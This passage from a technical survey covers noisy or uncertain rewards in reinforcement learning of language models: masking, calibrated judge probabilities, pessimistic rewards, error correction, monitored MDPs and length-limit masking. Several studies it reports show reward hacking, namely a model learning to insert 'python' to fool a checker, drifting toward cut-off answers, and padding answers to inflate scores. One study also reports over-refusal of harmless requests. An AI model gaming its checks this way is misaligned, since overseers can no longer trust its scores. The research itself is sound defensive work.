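The same doubtful answer can gain or lose probability, depending on how the other three answers in its group score. The next table gives its advantage for each possible result.

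| Other three answers | Scored zero | Pessimistic 0.3 | Probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | −0.75 | −0.525 | −0.30 |
| Two right | −0.50 | −0.275 | −0.05 |
| One right | −0.25 | −0.025 | +0.20 |
| None right | 0 | +0.225 | +0.45 |

A 60% chance of being right is better than usual on a problem the model mostly fails, and worse than usual on one it mostly solves. Masking produces no update in the first and last rows because the three remaining rewards are equal. In the last row, masking may discard the model's only success on a hard problem.

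Dropping the whole prompt also discards verdicts that the judge was sure about. If the judge is unsure of 10% of answers at random, 34% of groups of four and 57% of groups of eight contain at least one doubtful answer. With groups of eight, dropping every such prompt would therefore remove more than half the training data. In practice doubt clusters on particular prompts, so the rule would drop fewer prompts, but it would drop the same ones each time.

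Few studies compare these options directly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty verifiers, including automatic checkers and AI judges, in reinforcement learning. The nearest evidence on masking concerns answers that hit the length limit. In one study the survey cites, masking these answers helped when the limit was short but not when it was long, which may explain part of the disagreement between DAPO and Skywork.

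Another study in the survey compared errors in single verdicts with errors across whole groups. Reversing the rewards of up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of an error-free run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that many groups are unanimous. If all eight answers to an easy problem are right, reversing all eight rewards still leaves them equal, and the model learns nothing. Reversing only one gives that correct answer an advantage of −0.875, or −2.65 if the trainer divides by the standard deviation. A single doubtful verdict in an otherwise unanimous group is a good candidate for masking because the group's whole update would depend on it.

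### The judge's probability as the reward

Unlike the other replacements, a calibrated probability gives, on average, the same update that an answer key would have given. An answer key would give the fourth answer an advantage of +0.25 if it is right and −0.5 if it is wrong. With a 60% chance of being right, the average is $0.6 \times 0.25 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = -0.05$, which is also the advantage that a reward of 0.6 produces. The same holds for the other three answers.

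This works because subtracting a mean is a linear operation, and it stops working if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives four answers to a hard problem probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10 of being correct. Without the division, the last answer has an advantage of about 0.04. With it, the advantage is 1.73, the same as for a single certain success among three certain failures. The division rescales every group to the same spread, which removes the information that all four answers were probably wrong according to the judge.

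Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a probability as the reward, without the division. They used a typed decision model with 26 billion parameters, built by their company FuturixAI, and put one question to it about each answer: is the final answer correct? They averaged the probability over both orders of the two options, then corrected it with

$$r = \sigma\big(a \cdot \text{logit}(p) + b\big),$$

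where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They fitted $a$ and $b$ once, on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written, and kept them fixed during training. The model in training was Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems per step for 100 steps. Only the reward differed between runs.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No further training | 72.2% |
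| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary token probability, same base model | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision model | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random-reward control matters because earlier studies had found that some Qwen models improve even when their rewards carry no information. Here random rewards added less than a point, so most of the gain came from information in the judge's rewards. Although the judge had no reference answers, training on its rewards worked about as well as training on rewards from the answer key.

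The experiment is weaker evidence for calibration itself. The third row uses the same 27-billion-parameter model as a judge, with the same prompt and the same correction, but reads its ordinary token probabilities. These were clearly less well calibrated on the answers generated during training, with an expected calibration error of 0.141 against 0.074. But final accuracy differed by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 and one run per reward, and Agnihotri and Kapoor leave open which reward is better. They suggest that the difference was small because all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong in 57% of the groups, so better probabilities could help with fewer than half the updates.

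They then trained for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. The reward now included partial credit for the steps before the first error. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when training with the answer key, but one run per reward isn't enough to tell whether the difference is real. The judge had been slightly underconfident in the main run but was now overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, while only 17% were.

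In GRPO, a smaller gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers slows learning. Overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount would do no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes the error. On the hard problems, right answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, partial credit included, so the gap was 0.32, compared with 1 from an answer key. The two fitted constants came from answers of mixed difficulty, and Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about a hundred labelled hard answers.

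The same constants also worked poorly for code. When the judge gave a raw probability above 0.9, only 74% of programs were correct, compared with 87% of answers to maths problems. A judge that reads a program without running it can miss a rare input on which the program fails, and rescaling the judge's probabilities can't reveal that failure.

### Weighting the update

A developer may prefer to keep the verdict and shrink the update. With the weight $2c-1$ from earlier, a verdict of "right" at 60% confidence counts for 0.2. The result depends on whether the trainer applies this weight to the advantage or to the reward. Multiplying the fourth answer's advantage by 0.2 gives $0.2 \times 0.25 = +0.05$, which slightly reinforces an answer that should be slightly discouraged. If the trainer instead codes right answers as +1 and wrong ones as −1, and multiplies the *reward* by 0.2, the advantages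 are +0.7, +0.7, −1.3 and −0.1. These are exactly twice the advantages from using the probability as the reward. Weighting the advantage can shrink an update but never reverse it, even when the rest of the group did better than the doubtful answer is likely to have done.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight the advantages in a group by how precisely a reward model can score each answer. Their method, UARM, trains the reward model to predict a range of quantiles instead of a single score. The median is the reward, and a narrow band of quantiles around the most likely scores forms an interval. They use held-out examples to find how many quantiles the band must span to contain the true score 90% of the time. A wide interval means the model can't score the answer precisely.

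They treat the interval's width as measurement noise with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}$. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its rewards leaves an estimate of the real differences in quality, $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}$. The new advantage is

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}.$$

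The first factor is close to 1 for precisely scored answers and close to 0 for very uncertain ones.

The paper's example is a request for a brief, practical tip. One answer gives useful advice and scores 8. Another, long and full of buzzwords and bold type, scores 20, which raises the group's mean to 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. The weight is meant to bring the padded answer's advantage close to zero.

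It doesn't fix the first problem, because $\mu$ is still an unweighted mean that includes the score of 20. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the padded answer and 1 for each of the others. The padded answer's advantage falls to 0.40, but the useful answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula now divides by a smaller number. Masking the padded answer would have lowered the mean to 5.3, below the useful answer's score. A weighting scheme for GRPO needs to reduce both a doubtful reward's share of the mean and the update for the answer that received it.

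Pan and colleagues evaluate the reward model on fixed data. They select the half of the test answers with the narrowest intervals and measure how much of the variation in those answers' true scores the model explains.

| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

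The intervals therefore identify answers that the reward model scores accurately, and do so slightly better than the alternatives. But these experiments don't test the weighted advantage. The paper leaves broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work, although its abstract lists less reward hacking (high scores for answers that aren't better) among the benefits. The 90% guarantee also assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, but training steadily makes the model's answers less like them.

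Some evidence from actual training suggests that weighting can beat filtering. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the majority answer among a model's own attempts replaced the answer key. The researchers added a verifier with access to tools, whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Weighting the votes by its verdicts beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the verdicts to filter out answers made the results worse.

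### Pessimistic rewards

A calibrated probability gives the right update on average over the answers the supervisor scores. But reinforcement learning shifts the policy toward high-scoring answers, and the highest scores tend to include the most overestimated ones. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates this with three possible answers, the worst of which also has the least certain score. In 1,000 simulated sets of scores, a policy that took the scores at face value did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for a policy that accounted for their uncertainty.

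A pessimistic reward lowers uncertain scores before training. Hahami and colleagues derive one from a game. Let $p$ be the supervisor's distribution over the true reward. An imagined adversary replaces it with a gloomier distribution $Q$, and pays a price $\beta$ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $Q$ has moved from $p$. The adversary's best choice gives

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

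If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this simplifies to $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. The general formula includes three older rules for combining the scores of several reward models. It gives their average when $\beta$ is very large, their lowest score when $\beta$ is near zero, and their average minus a multiple of the variance when the uncertainty is normal.

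Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment leads to $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which *raises* the reward of an uncertain answer. Pessimism, which lowers that reward, comes from the further assumption that training will exploit the supervisor's errors.

For the doubtful answer in the group of four, the reward is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so the exact formula becomes $-\beta \log(0.4 + 0.6\,e^{-1/\beta})$.

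| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −119.4 |

The pessimistic reward of 0.3 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.36. To avoid tuning $\beta$, Hahami and colleagues suggest setting it by default to the constant that controls the model's pull towards its frozen earlier copy. Agnihotri and Kapoor set that constant to 0.001. At this value, the exact formula scores the doubtful answer as a failure, and even an answer with a 99% chance of being right would get a reward of only 0.005. The normal approximation gives the doubtful answer −119.4, although the scale runs from 0 to 1. Hahami and colleagues warn that the approximation is too pessimistic when $\beta$ is small, and that the two constants have different roles and needn't be equal. For right-or-wrong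 rewards, a developer should choose them separately.

In GRPO, a pessimistic reward affects training only through differences in uncertainty within a group. If all four answers to a prompt are equally uncertain, each loses the same amount of reward, and this penalty cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. A pessimistic reward can steer a model away from unusual answers, but it doesn't make training more cautious on prompts where the supervisor is equally unsure about every answer.

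Hahami and colleagues present a theory without training runs. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained language models with a related penalty. Their reward model, PURM, outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and learns both from ordinary comparisons by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the two score distributions. To measure uncertainty, they compute how much two such distributions overlap:

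$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{V}}\; e^{-\Delta^2/4V}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two means and $V$ is the sum of the two variances. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. An answer's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with other recent answers, and its reward is $\mu - \lambda u$, with $\lambda = 10$.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, which estimates the baseline with a second network instead of from a group of answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's.

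| Reward | Highest win rate | Step at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Average minus a multiple of the variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model won 14.6% of comparisons. The ensembles delayed the point where further training did harm but barely raised the peak win rate. PURM delayed the harm and raised the peak, using about a fifth of the computing resources. In examples from the paper, the model trained on ordinary rewards had begun to refuse harmless requests, while the PURM-trained model still answered them. PURM's advantage disappeared without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), and the model failed to learn a stable strategy when the penalty was too large ($\lambda = 50$).

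Caution about uncertain answers may not explain all of the improvement, because the overlap also shrinks when an answer's mean differs from the others. If every standard deviation is 1, an answer that scores 4 points above all the rest has an overlap of 0.14 and loses 1.4 points, while answers with identical means lose up to 10. The penalty then widens the lead of an answer with an exceptionally high score, such as one that exploits the reward model. A large $\sigma$ partly offsets this: if that answer's standard deviation were 4, it would lose 5.4 points. PURM's safety therefore depends on how well it estimates $\sigma$ for answers unlike those it learned from. Sun and colleagues did find higher average uncertainty on legal, mathematical and foreign-language data than on ordinary chat.

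Banerjee and colleagues leave the reward alone and use the uncertainty to hold the model closer to its starting point. Their training objective for an answer is

$$\hat r - \sigma^2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The pull back towards $\pi_0$ is strong for uncertain answers and weak for certain ones. They trained 80 models with this objective and 80 with the ordinary one for each of several pairings of language model and reward source, and the results varied less from run to run.

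The method's results depend on the zero point of the reward scale, a weakness that pessimistic rewards don't share. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(\hat r / \beta\sigma^2)$. If two answers both have a reward of 1, with variances of 1 and 4, and $\beta = 1$, the factors are 2.72 and 1.28, which favours the more certain answer. Subtracting 2 from both rewards changes the factors to 0.37 and 0.78, which favours the less certain one. Xu and colleagues pointed out that training on comparisons leaves the zero point undetermined, so a developer who uses a reward model trained this way has to set the zero point by other means.

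### A judge that may answer "Same"

A judge that compares answers can indicate doubt without giving a probability. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba used such a judge to reward answers to open-ended requests in *Open Rubric System*. For each prompt, the trainer picks one of the model's answers at random as an anchor and compares every other answer with it. The judge identifies how the two differ, writes weighted criteria based on those differences, and scores the answer on each criterion from −2 (worse than the anchor) to 2 (better). The reward is the weighted average of these scores. The judge does this twice, once with the answers in each order, and if a different answer wins each time, the system records "Same".

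In a training run with a 235-billion-parameter model, the judge rated about 30% of answer pairs "Same" at the start. The share rose to 45% by step 70 and then levelled off. On fixed test sets, the same judge gave this verdict for only 6% to 21% of pairs. Jia and colleagues explain that answers from one model are more alike than the answers paired in a test set. A threshold chosen on a test set can therefore discard far more pairs during training than the developer expected.

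The rise during training is harder to interpret. The answers may have become more alike, so that "Same" was correct, or they may have improved until the judge could no longer tell which was better. The order test gives the same result in both cases.

The model can still learn from an answer marked "Same". The trainer drops a prompt only when the number of "Same" pairs passes a threshold. In the remaining prompts, the natural score for "Same" is zero, level with the anchor. If two other answers beat the anchor by 1 point each, the group's rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the doubtful answer gets an advantage of −0.5. A developer who wants a conflict between the two readings to have no effect must also mask the answer.

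With this reward, the model averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for an ordinary reward model. Scoring answers one at a time under the same principles gave 69.4. Jia and colleagues did not run a version without the "Same" rule, so its share of the gain is unknown. Judging took 45% of each training step's time, and the second reading accounts for much of that.

### Correcting for known error rates

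A developer who knows how often a verifier is wrong can keep all its verdicts and correct for the errors. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If $r^*$ is the reward an answer deserves (1 or 0), the reward it gets on average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.7. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\rho^+$, so in GRPO without the division, errors shrink the gap between right and wrong answers to $J$ times its proper size. $J$ can be low even when accuracy is high. If 80% of answers are right, a checker that accepts everything is 80% accurate, but its $J$ is zero and its verdicts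 contain no information.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes during GRPO training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and a smaller $J$ only makes this slower. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Training runs on Python tasks with artificial errors changed direction at $J = 0$, as predicted.

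Real training runs stop before the model can make up for the delay that noise causes. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same study, a model trained with $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 without errors. The harm therefore depends on the kind of error as well as on $J$. Some models are also more sensitive to noise than the theory predicts. In another study, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 75.85% to 72.02% on MATH500, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ was still 0.4.

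The simplest correction inverts the formula:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

With the checker above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. Right answers then average $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 = 1$, and wrong ones average zero. However, the correction makes the rewards noisier. The two possible rewards are 1.43 apart when $J$ is 0.7 and 10 apart when $J$ is 0.1, so a single mistake by the checker can cause a very large update.

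Within one group, subtracting $\rho^+$ doesn't change the advantages, and dividing by $J$ multiplies them all by the same number. Dividing by the standard deviation would undo that scaling, which is why, Gupta and Joshi note, the published methods apply their corrections after that step. A correction can restore the strength of the reward relative to the pull towards the frozen copy, or balance prompts whose verifiers have different error rates. It can't identify which verdict in a group is wrong, so a right answer that the checker rejected still loses probability.

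A second approach, forward correction, needs only the rate of false rejections, which a trainer can estimate during the run by sending about 10% of the checker's rejections to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi added false rejections that depended on an answer's format, and report a score of 31.2 with forward correction and 20.4 without it. Corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers, and by up to 6.7 points on maths with reward models.

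These methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but they also depend on how hard the question is. In a study of AI judges outside reinforcement learning, the judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. A correction based on the overall rate would be too weak for the hardest problems and too strong for the easiest. The error rates also change as the model improves. The share of wrong answers that the judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. Forward correction failed even with the true error rates when the answer key contained a model's own typical mistakes.

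No published correction has been shown to work against errors that the model can learn to trigger. In one experiment in the survey, a checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Such answers were rare before training, so $J$ was initially high and the theory predicted a short delay. Instead, the model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, whereas accuracy with a sound checker was 85.6%.

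## When the model can steer towards outputs nobody judges

Skipping a label in a fixed dataset doesn't change the rest of the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so training changes how often each kind of answer appears. Over many steps, the model can start to write more of the kinds that the trainer skips and nobody judges.

### How skipped answers gain probability

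Take one prompt and a model with three possible answers: a correct one with probability $g$, a wrong one with probability $b$, and one that the trainer always skips, with probability $u$. Each answer has its own score $\theta_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The correct answer earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The baseline is the average over judged answers, $g/(g+b)$, so the advantages are $b/(g+b)$ for the correct answer, $-g/(g+b)$ for the wrong one and 0 for the skipped one. An exact policy gradient averages over everything the model could write instead of a sample. Because these advantages average to zero, it changes each score by the answer's probability times its advantage:

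$$\dot\theta_g = \frac{gb}{g+b}, \qquad \dot\theta_b = -\frac{gb}{g+b}, \qquad \dot\theta_u = 0$$

The skipped answer's score stays where it was, as the trainer intended. But its probability depends on all three scores. In a softmax, an answer gains probability when its score rises by more than the average, weighted by probability. That average is $gb(g-b)/(g+b)$, so

$$\dot u = -\,u\,\frac{g\,b\,(g-b)}{g+b}.$$

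The skipped share grows when the model is wrong more often than right. For example, if $g = 0.1$, $b = 0.6$ and $u = 0.3$, the wrong answer loses 0.0257 per unit of learning rate, and the correct and skipped answers gain 0.0129 each.

The table compares this with two other treatments. In the second row, the trainer counts the skipped answer as a zero in the average and then sets its advantage to zero.

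| Treatment of the third answer | Change in its probability, ordinary gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Masked and left out of the average | +0.0129 | 0 |
| Masked but counted in the average | +0.0095 | −0.0090 |
| Scored zero | +0.0018 | −0.0300 |

The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. It changes each probability by $\pi_i(A_i - \bar A)$, where $\bar A$ is the average advantage, so masking leaves the skipped share unchanged. The drift therefore comes from how ordinary gradient steps act on a softmax, rather than from rewards that favour the skipped answer.

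The drift also reverses if the model learns to solve the problem. In this example, the skipped share rises from 30% to a peak of 38%, when correct and wrong answers are equally common, and is back at 30% once the correct answer has a probability of 60%. The increase lasts only on problems that the model still mostly fails when training ends. If the model never gives the correct answer, all judged rewards are equal and the probabilities don't change.

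All this assumes a single prompt, three answers with separate scores, an exact gradient and no pull towards a frozen copy. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the speed of the drift but not its direction. Splitting up the wrong answers can change the direction. If the 60% is split among sixty wrong answers at 1% each, the skipped answer loses 0.0023, because the update barely lowers the score of any single wrong answer. In a language model, answers also share parameters, so an update that favours one long answer may make other long answers more likely. The formula shows that masking doesn't guarantee a stable skipped share, but not which way that share will drift in a real training run.

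### When the supervisor leaves the room

Reinforcement learning has a framework for rewards that exist but go unseen. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies *monitored* Markov decision processes, in which a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent observes either the true reward or $\bot$, which stands for "unobserved reward". Its goal is still to collect as much true reward as possible, seen or unseen.

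*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. This differs from a reward of zero, which is a judgment of the action.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested the difference with a simulated plant-watering robot. It earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for overwatering. At each step it could give up 0.2 points to see its reward. The best policy is to learn how to water and then stop checking the reward.

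An agent that treated $\bot$ as zero kept paying to have its reward observed at every step, since unobserved watering appeared to earn nothing. An agent that ignored unobserved steps, the closest counterpart to masking, ended up paying only when it watered. A third agent trained a reward model on the visible rewards and used the model's predictions at every step. It soon stopped paying and collected the most reward.

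A common way of exploring also fails when rewards are hidden. In this method, the agent starts by expecting a high reward from every action and lowers its expectations when the rewards it sees are smaller. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin near the start and a large one at the far end. The agent sees the coins' rewards only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. If it doesn't press the button, it never corrects its expectations, so it keeps valuing the coins equally and always takes the nearer one.

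Their algorithm separates exploring from collecting reward. At each step $t$, it finds the action that the agent has tried least often and counts the number of tries, $N$. If $(\log t)/N$ exceeds a threshold, the agent goes to try that action. Otherwise it does what seems best. They prove that this leads to the optimal policy if every reward is observable at least sometimes, and the algorithm outperformed existing methods on their test problems.

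If even one reward is never observable, the problem may be unsolvable, because no amount of experience can distinguish a world where that reward is high from one where it is low. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that is best in the worst case, which means assuming that every permanently hidden reward is as low as possible.

An agent that assumes the worst about unseen rewards from the start would never try to observe them, so the algorithm sets aside some episodes for trying. After $n$ failed attempts to observe a reward, the agent estimates its chance of seeing it as at most $1 - e^{-\beta/n}$. With $\beta = 3$, this limit is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. The agent gradually stops trying and settles on the worst-case assumption. The bound on learning time is inversely proportional to the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so a supervisor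 who is present 5% of the time could make learning twenty times slower than one who is always present.

In one test, an agent had to reach a treasure worth 1 point while avoiding squares worth −10 points whose reward it never saw. The cautious algorithm learned to avoid them. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting them because it never updated its random initial estimates, although starting with pessimistic estimates would have fixed this. Across 48 benchmarks, the cautious algorithm did better than the 2024 one on 43 and about equally well on the other five. Caution worked on the hidden squares because their rewards were bad. If one of them had held the treasure, the cautious agent would have missed it.

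Predicting the hidden rewards is less cautious than assuming the worst about them. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling showed rewards only in the left half of a room, the agent with a reward model watered plants about equally well in both halves. This problem is formally unsolvable, and an agent that assumed the worst about everything unseen would have stayed out of the right half.

The next experiment put cacti in the unmonitored half. The agent lost a point each time it watered one, but it never saw this penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked different in its input.

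To make the agent more careful, they trained 500 reward models and optimized the policy against the lowest reward from ten of them, drawn at random. With a single reward model, the agent had watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The cautious policy watered it a fifth as often, while watering ordinary plants in the unmonitored half slightly more often. Its caution depended on the reward models disagreeing, so it could fail if they all made the same mistake about a cactus.

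The theory assumes a truthful monitor, which either shows the real reward or hides it. It therefore covers skipped verdicts but not mistaken ones. If a trainer skips every verdict on some kind of answer, the problem is unsolvable for that kind, and what the model learns about those answers depends on how it generalizes from the judged ones.

### What happened when trainers masked cut-off answers

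Answers that hit the length limit provide a natural experiment, because trainers have masked them in some runs and penalized them in others, and they are easy to count.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compared the table's three treatments while training a 7-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token limit. At the start of training, about 40% of answers were cut off. That share rose steadily when the trainer masked those answers and left them out of the group's average, and fell sharply when it scored them zero. When the trainer masked them but counted them in the average, the result was in between.

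This is the order in the table, for both kinds of gradient, though neither column has the same pattern of rising and falling. The report explains the result by splitting the average reward into two factors:

$$\text{reward} = P(\text{finished}) \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}$$

Without a mask, a model can get more reward by finishing more often or by being right more often when it finishes. With the first mask, only the second increases its reward. A wrong answer then has a negative advantage and an unfinished one has zero advantage, so training favours running out of space over being wrong. With this mask, accuracy rose on finished answers but fell over all answers, which the report calls "a form of reward hacking".

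The extra length didn't make the model more capable, since all three versions were equally accurate with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The report suggests that masking a growing share of answers may have left too little data in each update. In Skywork's main run, which used no mask, the average answer length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 during this first stage, with no loss of accuracy at the longer limit.

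*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that answers grew longer in programming models. Masking more of the cut-off answers made length grow faster and level off closer to the limit. With full masking, performance peaked early and then dropped quickly. The researchers got steadier training and better final results by masking only a random portion of cut-off answers and never masking any that ended in repetition. Masking 30% of the eligible answers still made length grow about as fast as masking all cut-off answers. Unlike the Skywork team, they wanted longer answers, so the drift was partly a benefit.

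The length limit matters too, as in the study that Gupta and Joshi cite. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a model for maths and programming, compared masking with penalties at four successive limits. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers were initially cut off. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the model trained with penalties wrote shorter answers and scored higher, with 63.5% against 62.3% on the 2025 AIME maths competition and 48.0% against 45.1% on a programming benchmark. It remained ahead when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the masked model's lower scores weren't simply due to its longer answers running out of space.

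*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, also found that masking helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens and did little with a limit of 20,000. Masking made answers longer at the higher limit but shorter at the lower one, and that shortening is the main exception to the drift towards longer answers. Many of the answers cut off at the higher limit were stuck repeating themselves. Masking made these loops a smaller share of cut-off answers, though that share can fall even while cut-off answers become more common.

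The pattern probably arises because a short limit interrupts sound reasoning, which makes most penalties mistaken, while a long one mostly catches answers that were not making progress and deserve the penalty. *DAPO* ended up using a penalty as well. Masking had raised the system's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%. The score rose again, from 38% to 41%, when a later step added a penalty that began at 16,384 tokens and grew gradually up to the limit of 20,480.

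A model can easily change the length of its answers. Answers that leave an AI judge unsure may be harder to produce on purpose, and no comparable experiment has measured whether masking them makes them more common.

### Checkers that can be trusted only when they reject

Some checkers are reliable only when they reject an answer. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on inputs the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability. They measured it on answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model before further training.

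| Checker and test set | Rejected answers that are wrong | Passed answers that are wrong | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests, CodeContests (programs) | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| Public tests, TACO (programs) | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| Constraint checks, ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| The model itself, OlympiadBench (maths and science) | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

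Their method, NOPO, learns only from the rejections. For a group of $G$ answers of which $c$ pass, the loss is

$$L = \frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i\ \text{rejected}} \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The push against a rejected answer weakens as the answer's probability falls below its value under the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability receives 18% of the original push. The factor $c/G$ reduces the update when few answers in the group pass, and removes it when none do. Xu and colleagues include this factor because the model can learn from rejections what to avoid, but not what to write instead.

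The table shows how often at least one of several attempts at a CodeContests problem was right.

| Training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 41.2% | 51.1% |
| GRPO, treating passes as correct | 37.2% | 43.8% | 48.5% |
| NOPO | 26.9% | 50.5% | 67.0% |

With 16 attempts, NOPO averaged 52.9% across five test sets and GRPO averaged 48.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 52.1% and 48.3%. GRPO scored higher in only one of the ten comparisons, on OlympiadBench, where the larger model detected 9% of its own wrong answers. But with a single attempt on CodeContests, GRPO scored ten points higher. NOPO therefore suits developers who can generate many programs and test them thoroughly, but it's a poor choice when users will see only one answer.

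Learning only from rejections also doesn't stop wrong answers that pass from gaining probability. The probability taken from rejected answers has to go somewhere, and some of it goes to skipped ones. Averaged over everything the model could write, pushing rejected answers down moves the model in the same direction as pushing accepted answers up, because their probabilities sum to 1:

$$-\nabla_\theta P(\text{rejected}) = \nabla_\theta P(\text{accepted})$$

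NOPO and GRPO therefore start out in the same direction, on average, on any one prompt. They differ in how they treat the particular answers in a small group, in the weakening of NOPO's push, and in how much weight they give each prompt. GRPO with the usual division gives a prompt with a 10% pass rate about 1.7 times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate, while NOPO gives it only a fifth of the weight.

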